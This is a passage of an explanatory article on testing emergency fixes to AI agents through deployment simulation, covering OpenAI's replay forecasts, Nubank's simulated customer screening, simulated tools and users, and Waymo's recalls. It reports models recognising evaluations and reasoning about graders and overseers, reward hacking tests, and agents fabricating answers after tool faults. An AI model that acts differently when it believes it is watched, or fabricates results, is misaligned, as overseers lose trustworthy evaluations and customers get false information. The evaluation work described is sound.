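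r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the effect of changed traffic, because the model and the simulator are the same and only the prefixes differ. The second measures the effect of the simulator, because the traffic is the same and only the setting differs. These effects can cancel, so if older traffic doubles a rate and the simulator halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

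The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error in the calculator-hacking forecast, and the simulator must account for the rest, a factor of eight or more.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, which they say they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search in April returns different pages from one in January. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so one would expect a poor imitation of the tools to disturb it.

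Traffic may matter more in other settings. The study covered successive models in one product, used by much the same people for much the same things, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Rates also varied considerably within each deployment. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt during those weeks make the comparison less clear. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get wide coverage, but now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

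An operator can check the simulator before a fix exists by replaying the old version on its own recent traffic and comparing the results with the live records. Suppose the shop's records show that the old agent wrongly refused 20 of 1,000 valid claims, but in the replay it refuses only 2. The simulator is then missing something that triggers most of those refusals in live use, so a clean result from the candidate would be little evidence that it handles valid claims correctly.

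OpenAI now reports this check alongside its forecasts. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the old model's simulated and live rates differ by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the differences for disallowed content are small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour are not.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

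A replay that finds no problems can also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested, because it may follow a new instruction in the simulator but not with real customers. OpenAI says this evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's live conversations, its simulated replies to the same kind of traffic, and its transcripts from traditional evaluations, including tests for scheming, coding exercises and competition mathematics. They then had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classify each transcript as real use or a test.

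| Measure | Live use | Deployment Simulation | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classes the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

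A monitor also read the transcripts and rated, from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about graders and overseers had affected the model's decisions. The average was about 50 in the scheming tests and 73 in the reward hacking tests, but below 0.1 in both live and simulated conversations. If those ratings are roughly right, traditional alignment tests partly measure how a model behaves when it is thinking about graders and overseers.

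The replay's good result may not last, because GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model and a more capable one might notice cues that it missed. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentions being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside tester, thought this seriously weakened its tests. Operators therefore have reason to use real conversations and to repeat the detection check with the model they run.

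An engineer can easily make a replay of real customer messages look like a test. It will if every order number is 12345, the buyer's name is Test Customer, and the order system instantly reports the same kettle each time.

### Operators without logs

Some operators have no conversations to replay, because the product is new or because they promised customers not to keep any. Outside auditors have none either. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute called WildChat, which researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. The team took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

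The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to base a release on. Auditors usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When the team hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

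It is surprising that chats with such old models work at all. They may work better for OpenAI than for other developers, because they came from users of OpenAI's models and the team checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT.

For the shop, WildChat would be a last resort. Replaying it might show that the new refund line has made the agent curt with everyone, but few of its conversations are about late parcels. Old emails to the shop's customer service staff would probably be a better source, even though people write differently to a person than to an AI agent.

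### Using the method on an emergency fix

None of the releases in the study was an emergency fix, so what follows is inference. In one respect, the effects of a fix should be easier to predict than those of a new model, because the model, tools and customers usually stay the same and the traffic was recorded only a few days before the release. But the fix's side effects may be small, and errors in an imperfect simulator can easily hide them.

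The best protection is to run both versions on the same prefixes and compare their simulated rates, using the ratio r_c(X→Y) / r_c(Y→Y). If the simulator cuts a behaviour to a third of its live rate for both versions, the ratio does not change. Comparing the candidate's simulated rate with the old version's live rate would instead make a fix that does nothing appear to cut the behaviour by two-thirds. The study's direction forecasts already compared simulated rates, and OpenAI now does the same for new releases, explaining that this removes such distortions.

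Distortions cancel out only if they affect both versions equally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but cautioned that removing personal details from the conversations might be causing false alarms, at different rates for the two models. A shop that blanks out order numbers could have a similar problem if the new line makes the agent stricter about them. It would be safer to replace each real number with a realistic invented one and use that invented number in the simulated order system too.

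The comparison also produces false alarms by chance. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time, and did not correct for the number of categories it tested. With 20 categories, this threshold would produce about two false alarms even if the two versions were identical. OpenAI found a 40 per cent increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk.

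Someone should read the flagged replies before anyone acts on the numbers. When GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than its predecessor on hateful content in the challenging prompts, OpenAI looked at the cases and found that users had asked the model to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows.

Reading the replies is practical for the shop because the engineer can skip every case where the two versions make the same decision. If she replays 2,000 messages and the versions decide differently on 40, two people can read those 40 pairs of replies in an hour or so. Some of the differences will be random, so she should also run the old version twice on the same messages. If its two runs differ on 35 messages, a total of 40 is not alarming, though one of the 40 may still be the kettle case.

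However, a purely random sample would probably miss cases like the kettle. If one message in 20 concerns a refund, 2,000 messages contain about 100 refund requests, and if 2 per cent of those are late claims for faulty goods, only about two are like hers. The engineer should add several hundred extra refund conversations and count them separately. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for very rare failures, oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rate, but they leave it to future work. The random part of the sample is still necessary because a new prompt line can also affect answers on unrelated topics, such as gift wrapping.

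During an incident, "the latest traffic" may be unusual. Once the shop withdrew the refund tool and passed refunds to its staff, the agent's records no longer included normal refund conversations. Saturday's records may be unusual too, if word had spread that the agent was paying out. The last ordinary fortnight before the fault is probably a better choice, unless the shop has since started a sale or changed its delivery company.

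Each prefix also contains the old agent's earlier messages. In some prefixes, the old agent will already have promised a refund that the customer should not get, and the candidate has to decide whether to honour the promise. The shop will face this problem for a few days after release, when customers return to open conversations, but the engineer can learn little from these prefixes about how the fixed agent handles new conversations. The engineer should group them separately and ask the manager what the right answer is.

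The replay has to include every part of the system that the fix touches. OpenAI's forecasts for disallowed content cover the model without ChatGPT's filters, so the same procedure would not test an emergency change to a filter. A replay of the refund agent also needs the agent's tools. OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents by simulating their tools, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a run on more than 54,000 internal tasks.

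All of this is much easier for an operator who has prepared. OpenAI describes building the system as a one-time effort, after which the team can reuse its prefixes and graders. The shop could keep a few thousand conversations ready, replace the oldest each week, and write graders for the half-dozen mistakes that would upset customers most. It should not rewrite a grader between testing the old version and the new one. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release because it had changed the simulation system in the meantime.

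The largest gap for an emergency is that each conversation stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments. That may well be right for average rates across millions of ChatGPT users, but a customer who wants her money back has more reason to persist. She might argue, ask for a manager, or say that the parcel did arrive last week after all. If the old agent would have paid her at once, the shop's records don't show what she does when the new one refuses.

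## Simulated users and tools for systems that act

Suppose a customer asked for a refund on a jacket, the old agent paid it at once, and the customer replied, "Great, thanks!" If the candidate agent instead asks when the jacket arrived, the recorded reply doesn't answer the question. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) gives similar examples, such as a recorded "yes" or "that one" after the agent has asked a different question.

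Recorded tool results have the same weakness. If the old agent never looked up the delivery date, the records contain no result to return when the candidate looks it up. The engineer could connect the candidate to the real order and payment systems, but every wrong refund in the test would cost the shop money. Williams and colleagues describe this dilemma for coding agents. Rebuilding the exact state of every outside system can be impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

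The engineer needs both a simulated user and a tool simulator. Language models often serve as both, and either simulator can make a bad fix look good.

### One simulated run

Suppose the engineer wants to know how the candidate handles the broken kettle. She starts with a persona, a short description of the customer for the simulated user to play. This customer bought a £39 kettle that stopped working in its third month, wants her money back, and writes short, slightly irritated messages.

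The simulated user opens with "kettle's dead, can i get a refund". The candidate asks for the order number, and the simulated user supplies one. The candidate then calls the order lookup. The test software intercepts the call and passes it to the tool simulator, which generates a record to fit the persona: one kettle, £39, delivered 74 days ago, no refund so far. The record has to stay consistent for the rest of the conversation, so a second lookup must return the same delivery date, and if the candidate issues a refund, the next lookup must show it.

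The run ends when the customer has her refund, when she clearly won't get one, or after a fixed number of messages, so that the two language models don't keep talking indefinitely. The engineer wrote the persona, so she knows the right outcome in advance, and a simple program can check the log for exactly one refund of £39. A grader can read the conversation for faults that the log doesn't show, such as a promise that the money will arrive within the hour.

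Another persona might lie and say his jacket came last week, when it came 47 days ago. The simulated user has to tell the lie while the tool simulator returns the true date. If the tool simulator takes the false date from the conversation and invents a matching record, the candidate will issue a refund it shouldn't, and the grader will mark the refund as correct.

### How Nubank screens its support agents

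*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of testing at Nubank, a digital bank whose agents help customers in Brazil with card delivery and replacement. Nubank used Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI and the rest for Nubank, so they all had some interest in a good result. All the changes tested were ordinary improvements rather than emergency fixes.

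The screening procedure has five steps:

1. The team states what it expects the change to do, and fixes the result that the candidate must achieve.
2. It runs the current version in the simulator and keeps those conversations as a baseline.
3. It runs the candidate with the same simulator settings, including the same mix of requests.
4. The same graders score both sets of conversations.
5. A candidate that meets the criterion can go on to a live A/B test, which compares two versions on real customers. The team revises or reconsiders any other candidate and compares it with the same baseline again.

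Setting the criterion first prevents the team from choosing whichever measure the candidate did well on. If someone adds a grader later, it has to score the baseline too. The baseline changes only when a candidate replaces the live version, so a series of candidates can't pass just because each is only slightly worse than the one before. The shop might require that the new agent refund none of 200 simulated late claims from customers who had changed their minds, and that it wrongly refuse no more claims for faulty goods than the old agent did.

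Generating a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average, which is fast enough for an emergency. But most of the engineering effort went into connecting the agent to the simulator, and the team then had to keep the tool descriptions, examples and login arrangements up to date. The shop could not do all this on the Saturday.

Alcobaça and colleagues also report that simulation made the whole development cycle 4.8 times faster, but this figure comes from comparing two different agents. Ten versions of the bank's Card Delivery agent took 212 days, or 21.2 days each. Five versions of its successor, Card Management, took 22 days, or 4.4 days each. The successor started with the older agent's prompts and tools, so some of the gain may not be due to simulation.

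The screen caught failed tool calls and a server set up without a tool-call parser, which recognises when a model's output is a request to use a tool. It also caught edits that seem to have made the agent worse. The first version of Card Management handed customers to a human unnecessarily in 22.4 per cent of simulated conversations, and the rate rose to 34.0 per cent after someone revised its prompt and tool instructions by hand. In a version with a different architecture, the rate rose from 28.8 to 34.0 per cent after a similar revision. The rate fell to 16.0 per cent in the fifth version, whose prompt the team had revised using simulated examples. Adding a line to a prompt in an emergency is also a manual revision, usually made by someone with less time.

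### Does the simulator match real customers?

To check Snowglobe, the team used four versions of Card Delivery that had already been live. It compared 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones, and set aside another 4,000 real conversations to configure the simulators.

The first of its four checks, on length, went badly. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words over three messages, while simulated customers wrote 111 words over six. Almost a quarter of real conversations had only one customer message. The second check converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the averages for each set. The simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than a set of off-topic conversations was, but that is an easy standard to meet.

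In the third check, graders looked for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a replacement card or giving a long-winded answer. The average failure rates were:

| Version of Card Delivery | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the other two. The correlation between the columns is 0.74, which the paper calls high, but four versions are too few for that to mean much. If two sets of four numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so chance would produce 0.74 or more about 13 per cent of the time. A random ranking would match the real order at least this well one time in six. Collecting more conversations would make each percentage more precise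 but would not increase the number of versions compared.

The simulator overstated the difference between versions, which is a more serious concern for an operator. Version 2's failure rate was 22.5 points higher than version 1's in simulation, but the real gap was 2.9 points. Alcobaça and colleagues intend the simulator only for finding differences large enough to affect a decision, and leave smaller ones to live tests. These figures suggest that even a large simulated difference may be small in live use.

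The researchers also built a simpler simulator by prompting one model to play the customer and another to play the tools. It ranked version 4, the best in real use, as the worst, and its results had a correlation of −0.09 with the real ones. The earlier caution about four versions applies here too. Still, an engineer who builds a simulator on the day of an incident will probably build something closer to this one than to Snowglobe.

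For the fourth check, seven specialists read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with version 4, without being told which was which and with the tool calls hidden. They identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77 per cent overall, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Snowglobe's simulated customers were fairly convincing, but the specialists could usually spot them.

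The bank then ran two live A/B tests. In the first, Card Management replaced Card Delivery. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 5.7). A satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors, rose by 36.7 points (32.8 to 40.6). These large gains show that the new agent was better. But it also handled a wider range of requests, and no third group used a version developed without simulation, so the test cannot establish how much of the improvement came from the simulator.

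The second live test is more informative because it changed the model within the same agent. The team had tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulation, this model failed the information-retrieval check 35.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing model, so the team improved its prompt before testing it with customers. In live use, the share of sessions completed without a human rose by 8.8 percentage points (8.0 to 9.7), and satisfaction did not change detectably. The study reports no live test of a candidate that the screen rejected, so it doesn't measure how often the simulator rejects a good change.

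### OpenAI's simulated tools for coding agents

A bank's agent may need only a few tool calls per conversation, but a coding agent can make hundreds, and each may depend on files that an earlier call changed. Williams and colleagues tried to simulate this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using about 120,000 trajectories (full records of what an agent read, wrote and did during a task) from the company's own staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. The newer GPT-5.5 repeated the last turn of each task, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the responses to GPT-5.5's tool calls.

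The researchers gave the tool simulator four kinds of context:

- It had the original trajectory. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4, it could get the same result, including any temporary fault in an outside service. Such faults matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, where it could run commands that needed no network and return the real output.
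- It could search a database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations to see what a typical answer looked like.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could find out what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

The shop could supply much the same things: Saturday's conversations, a copy of Saturday's order database, a log of earlier refund calls, and read-only access to the delivery company's tracking service.

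To measure realism, the researchers showed a second instance of GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra context, this judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four kinds of context, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, using agents to improve the simulator's prompt and the judge's prompt in turn over eight rounds. The judge was also the same model as the simulator, so it might share its blind spots.

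Even a perfect judge's verdict would be of little use for estimating failure rates. Suppose the shop's real payment service times out in one conversation out of 50, and the old agent pays twice whenever this happens. A tool simulator that never times out will never reveal the double payments. A judge that knows only real conversations contain timeouts will pick the real one whenever a timeout appears and guess the other 98 per cent of the time. It will still choose the simulated conversation in 49 per cent of pairs, so the simulator would pass the realism test.

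OpenAI's chat forecasts had the same gap: the simulated chats passed for real use, yet the forecast for calculator hacking was far too low.

For Codex, Williams and colleagues also compared failure rates directly, and found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records when it repeated its own tasks with simulated tools. This is better evidence than the judge's guesses, but it covers a favourable case. A model that repeats its own task tends to make similar calls, so the original trajectory contains most of the answers. The researchers say this context becomes less useful when a new model takes a very different path, which is what an emergency fix usually aims to make the agent do at the point where it used to go wrong.

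### Where simulated tools go wrong

A language model that simulates a tool usually works from a schema, a written description of what the tool accepts and returns. *SynthTools* (2025) tested such a simulator with eight to ten difficult calls per tool. It answered every call correctly for 57 per cent of the tools and made one mistake for another 32 per cent. In 58.3 per cent of its mistakes, it rejected a call that should have succeeded, mainly because the schema gave too little detail and the simulator made up the tool's behaviour. If the shop's schema doesn't mention refunds for faulty goods after 30 days, the simulator may refuse one, and the engineer may waste an hour looking for a fault in the candidate.

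*Gecko* (2026) provides similar evidence. A language model judged whether an agent had completed its tasks, first with real tools and then with simulated ones. It recognised 96.7 per cent of the successes with real tools and 91.3 per cent with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5 per cent of the failures in both cases, missing one in eight. With simulated tools, the judge therefore mistook more successes for failures but did not miss more failures.

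A simulator has to invent fewer responses if it can reuse recordings of real ones. In *Firefly* (2026), 78.9 per cent of the simulator's responses were exact copies of real ones. It adapted a recording when a new call differed only slightly, and returned an error when the call was unlike anything on record. Returning an error for unfamiliar calls is risky when testing a fix. If the shop's candidate is the first version to look up delivery dates, every lookup will return an error, and the candidate may refuse everybody because of errors that occur only in the simulator.

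An operator can test the tool simulator separately, before any incident. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reconstructed the situation just before each recorded call to a real tool, sent the simulator the same call, and compared the two responses. The comparison showed that a simpler simulator returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. The difference matters when an agent retries after "service busy" but gives up after "order not found".

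### Simulated customers compared with people

Several studies have replaced the simulated user with people and kept everything else the same. Two used τ-bench, a public test in which an agent serves airline or shop customers and a program checks whether the final database is right. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent.

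The simulated customers made the work easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, whereas a person might write only "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people, and almost never wrote a short one. On an index of similarity to human behaviour, the best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. The researchers used their findings to write a more realistic prompt for one model and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

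Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent depending on which model simulated the user. They also had people in four countries try 18 shop tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time. Some of these differences may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and an agent can fail a task five times through bad luck.

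Simulated results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with the first group, in 39.4 per cent of tasks compared with 50.6 per cent. A fix that passes in simulation could therefore fail more often for some of the shop's customers than for others. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated users and 24.5 per cent of those with people. The people more often misunderstood something or left out a request.

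The people in both studies were playing a part, so they had no money at stake and had agreed to finish the task. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified that message and the real one. The simulator closely matched customers who went on to buy. For customers who didn't, 25.1 per cent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. The simulated customers tended to ask about the price where real ones said "not now" and stopped replying.

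Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced its average error to a fifth, but mostly because it made the simulated buyers too reluctant. The gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. An engineer can't assume that adding "you may give up at any time" to a persona will make the right customers give up.

Refund customers differ from sales prospects because they already want something from the shop. What matters most for the fix is how they react when the agent says no. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied a similar moment in the public WildChat conversations, where the assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user had claimed. These are the percentages of users who objected in their next message:

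| Who wrote the next message | After disagreement | After agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

GPT-6 Luna objected equally often in both cases and seemed to respond instead to whether the assistant was right. When a grader judged the assistant's disagreement mistaken, Luna objected 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.8 per cent for real users. When the grader judged it correct, the figures were 21.1 and 19.3 per cent. The other models reacted to disagreement more as people do, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 objected far too often overall. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did all the labelling, the Claude models ran on only 200 conversations, and one of two alternative graders found almost no difference between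 Luna and real users.

If the pattern carries over to refunds, it would hide the fault the shop most needs to find. Suppose the candidate wrongly refuses the kettle refund. The simulated customer identifies the mistake and disputes it, the candidate rechecks the request and issues the refund, and the grader records a correct result. A real customer may be less likely to argue and may leave without her money. The engineer can guard against this by grading the candidate's first decision as well as the final outcome.

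Other studies have had better results with simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on mathematics tutoring and writing documents. When the simulated users had profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of the assistants agreed fairly well with human ratings (a rank correlation of about 0.7 on both tasks). In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers checked 312 replies from a simulated user and judged four to be wrong. Changing the model behind the simulated user made little difference to the agent's scores.

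These findings are compatible with the negative ones. Students and people asking an assistant to run an errand have good reason to cooperate, and the *AppWorld-UL* reviewers asked whether a person might plausibly give each reply. A set of replies can be unrealistic even if each one is plausible, for instance because far too few simulated customers give up.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare versions broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The shop could do this during an emergency. Two staff members who know how customers complain could play 20 customers in an hour or two, including a few who accept the first refusal and leave.

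### What the simulators leave out

Nubank's simulation covers the agent up to its tool calls, but does not test the systems behind the tools, how long they take to respond, or what they change. A real payment service might send a refund and then lose the connection before confirming it. Receiving no confirmation, the shop's agent would try again and pay the refund twice. A tool simulator that always returns "refund issued" cannot reproduce this failure.

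Agents often handle tool faults badly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues that canned error messages and simulated writes that change nothing can't reproduce real faults, such as a locked database or a result cut off halfway. Among the agents tested on real faults, the rate of correct recovery ranged from 19 to 68 per cent, and 6 to 26 per cent of runs ended with the agent confidently making something up. Faults that returned partial data were the most dangerous, with fabrication in up to 38 per cent of runs. When a tool refused a request outright, the agent usually reported that it had failed. The engineer should therefore include a few incomplete order records and lost confirmations in the simulated runs, although she can only include faults she has thought of.

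The simulation also leaves out load, because each Snowglobe conversation runs in its own sandbox and shares no records with the others. In the live shop, a customer can open two chats about one kettle, or an employee can refund it by hand while the agent is doing the same. These collisions are most likely just after an emergency fix is released. The shop has held back refund requests since Saturday, and when it restores the refund tool, they may all reach the payment service within a few minutes. A service that answers one request in half a second might take 20 seconds under that load, long enough for the agent or the customer to send the same request again.

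Conventional software tests are better suited to these problems. If the payment provider offers a test account, the engineer can connect the candidate to it, send several hundred requests at once, delay some of the confirmations, and count the refunds for each order.

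## Driving simulators and Waymo's repeated recalls

Unlike a customer waiting for a refund agent, the people around a robotaxi keep moving, and some react to what it does. Engineers testing a driving fix therefore have to simulate both what the car's sensors would detect and what everyone nearby would do next.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has an unusually detailed public record of urgent fixes because it must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its reports give exact dates for incidents, restrictions and software updates, but contain almost nothing about testing. The reports on school buses, floods and the spring 2026 freeway incidents do not mention simulation, so outsiders can't tell which of the usual test methods Waymo applied to those fixes.

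### From a recording to the road

Suppose a robotaxi drove between two cones into a closed freeway lane, and an engineer has changed the software to prevent this. The quickest test is log replay, in which she feeds the camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data from that drive into the changed software. This is a good way to check perception, because she can see whether the software recognises the cones and from how far away.

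Log replay stops being valid soon after the candidate does something the original car did not. If the original car held a steady 25 metres per second (about 56 mph) and the candidate brakes at 3 metres per second squared, then after t seconds of braking the candidate is ½ × 3 × t² metres behind the original car's recorded position. After one second the gap is 1.5 metres, and the recording is still a fair guide. After four seconds the gap is 24 metres, and the recorded images show the cones from a place the candidate has not reached.

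The recorded traffic is also wrong by then. A truck that followed the original car at a safe distance will continue at its recorded speed and hit the braking candidate, which makes a good fix look dangerous, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. A bad fix can also look safe if a driver in the next lane braked to let the original car in, because the recorded driver will brake at the same point even if the candidate swerves across without warning.

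Re-simulation deals with this by turning the recording into a scene whose road users can respond. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's scene generator Genie 3 and produces camera and lidar data for events the fleet has rarely or never encountered, including floods and tornadoes. Waymo argues that simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually when the car strays too far from the recorded route, because the recording has no views from there. It says a generative model works better in these cases. These are Waymo's own claims, and realistic scenes don't guarantee accurate failure rates, just as realistic chats didn't guarantee them for OpenAI.

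An older research simulator from Waymo, Waymax (Gulino, Fu and colleagues, 2023), leaves out images and represents road users as moving boxes. It runs fast but cannot test whether a car recognises a cone. Other vehicles either follow their recorded paths or react according to simple rules. Gulino and colleagues found that driving software trained in simulated traffic could overfit to it, so an engineer should check a good result by repeating the test with traffic that behaves differently.

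Once the scene is adjustable, she can turn one incident into 180 scenes by combining five cone spacings, four approach speeds, three kinds of lighting and three levels of traffic. She also needs scenes in which the car should keep going, such as cones stacked on the shoulder or a reopened lane with its warning signs still up. Without them, a candidate fix that brakes hard for every cone would pass, and hard braking on a freeway can cause a crash.

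On a closed course, the car, the cones and the wet tarmac are real, but staff can set up only a limited number of scenes a day and can't safely surround the car with fast traffic. Engineers can also use the course to check the simulator. If the car stops 10 metres short of the cones on the course but 30 metres short in a simulation of the same scene, the engineer has to explain the difference before she relies on the other 179 results. Waymo has combined the two methods in its collision-avoidance tests, which Kusano and colleagues described in 2022. The tests run in simulations built partly from sensor data recorded on a test track. They cover emergencies that other road users cause, so software could do well on them and still drive into a closed lane.

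The last step is limited use on public roads, usually with a trained specialist behind the wheel at first. Unusual road closures might not come up in weeks of ordinary driving, so it makes sense to send the test cars to scheduled roadworks.

### What a software recall records

A recall of driving software is mainly a legal record and does not have to take any cars off the road. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) carries a correction on this point. The fix can also come months before the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed in May 2025, covers 1,212 cars with software from before a 7 November 2024 release.

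A similar problem arose with police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. The robotaxi stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, then drove on and hit another car. Waymo rolled out an update between mid-September and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed the recall on 19 November. Neither account mentions an interim measure during the six months between the collision and the end of the rollout.

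For an emergency, the dates that matter are those of the holding measure and the software fix:

| Fault | Holding measure | Software fix | Time between them | Validation, as disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | None reported | 5–17 November 2025 | Not applicable | "Successful validation", with no method |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | Restrictions by weather and location, 20 April | Still in development on 6 May | At least 16 days | Nothing in the recall report |
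| Freeway roadworks, spring 2026 | Freeway driving restricted, 19 May | 16–29 June | 28 days to the first cars, 41 to the last | Nothing in the recall report |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | California ban, 11 November; Waymo's pause elsewhere by 17 November | Still in development on 30 November | At least 19 days from the ban | Nothing in press accounts |

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that this was a regression from an ordinary release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature that kept the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions,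 it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Engineers who tested the new predictions separately could easily have missed this, because the fault came from their combination with the older feature.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. The first cars received it six days later and the last on 17 November, 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

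The recall report lists no restriction on driving near schools in the meantime. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had counted five more incidents in November that it said came after the update. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The rollout took almost two weeks, so some of the five cars may not yet have had the new software.

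NHTSA reopened the dispute on 6 November 2026, when it began a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The site points out that opening a query is not a finding against Waymo and that the total number of incidents is not public.

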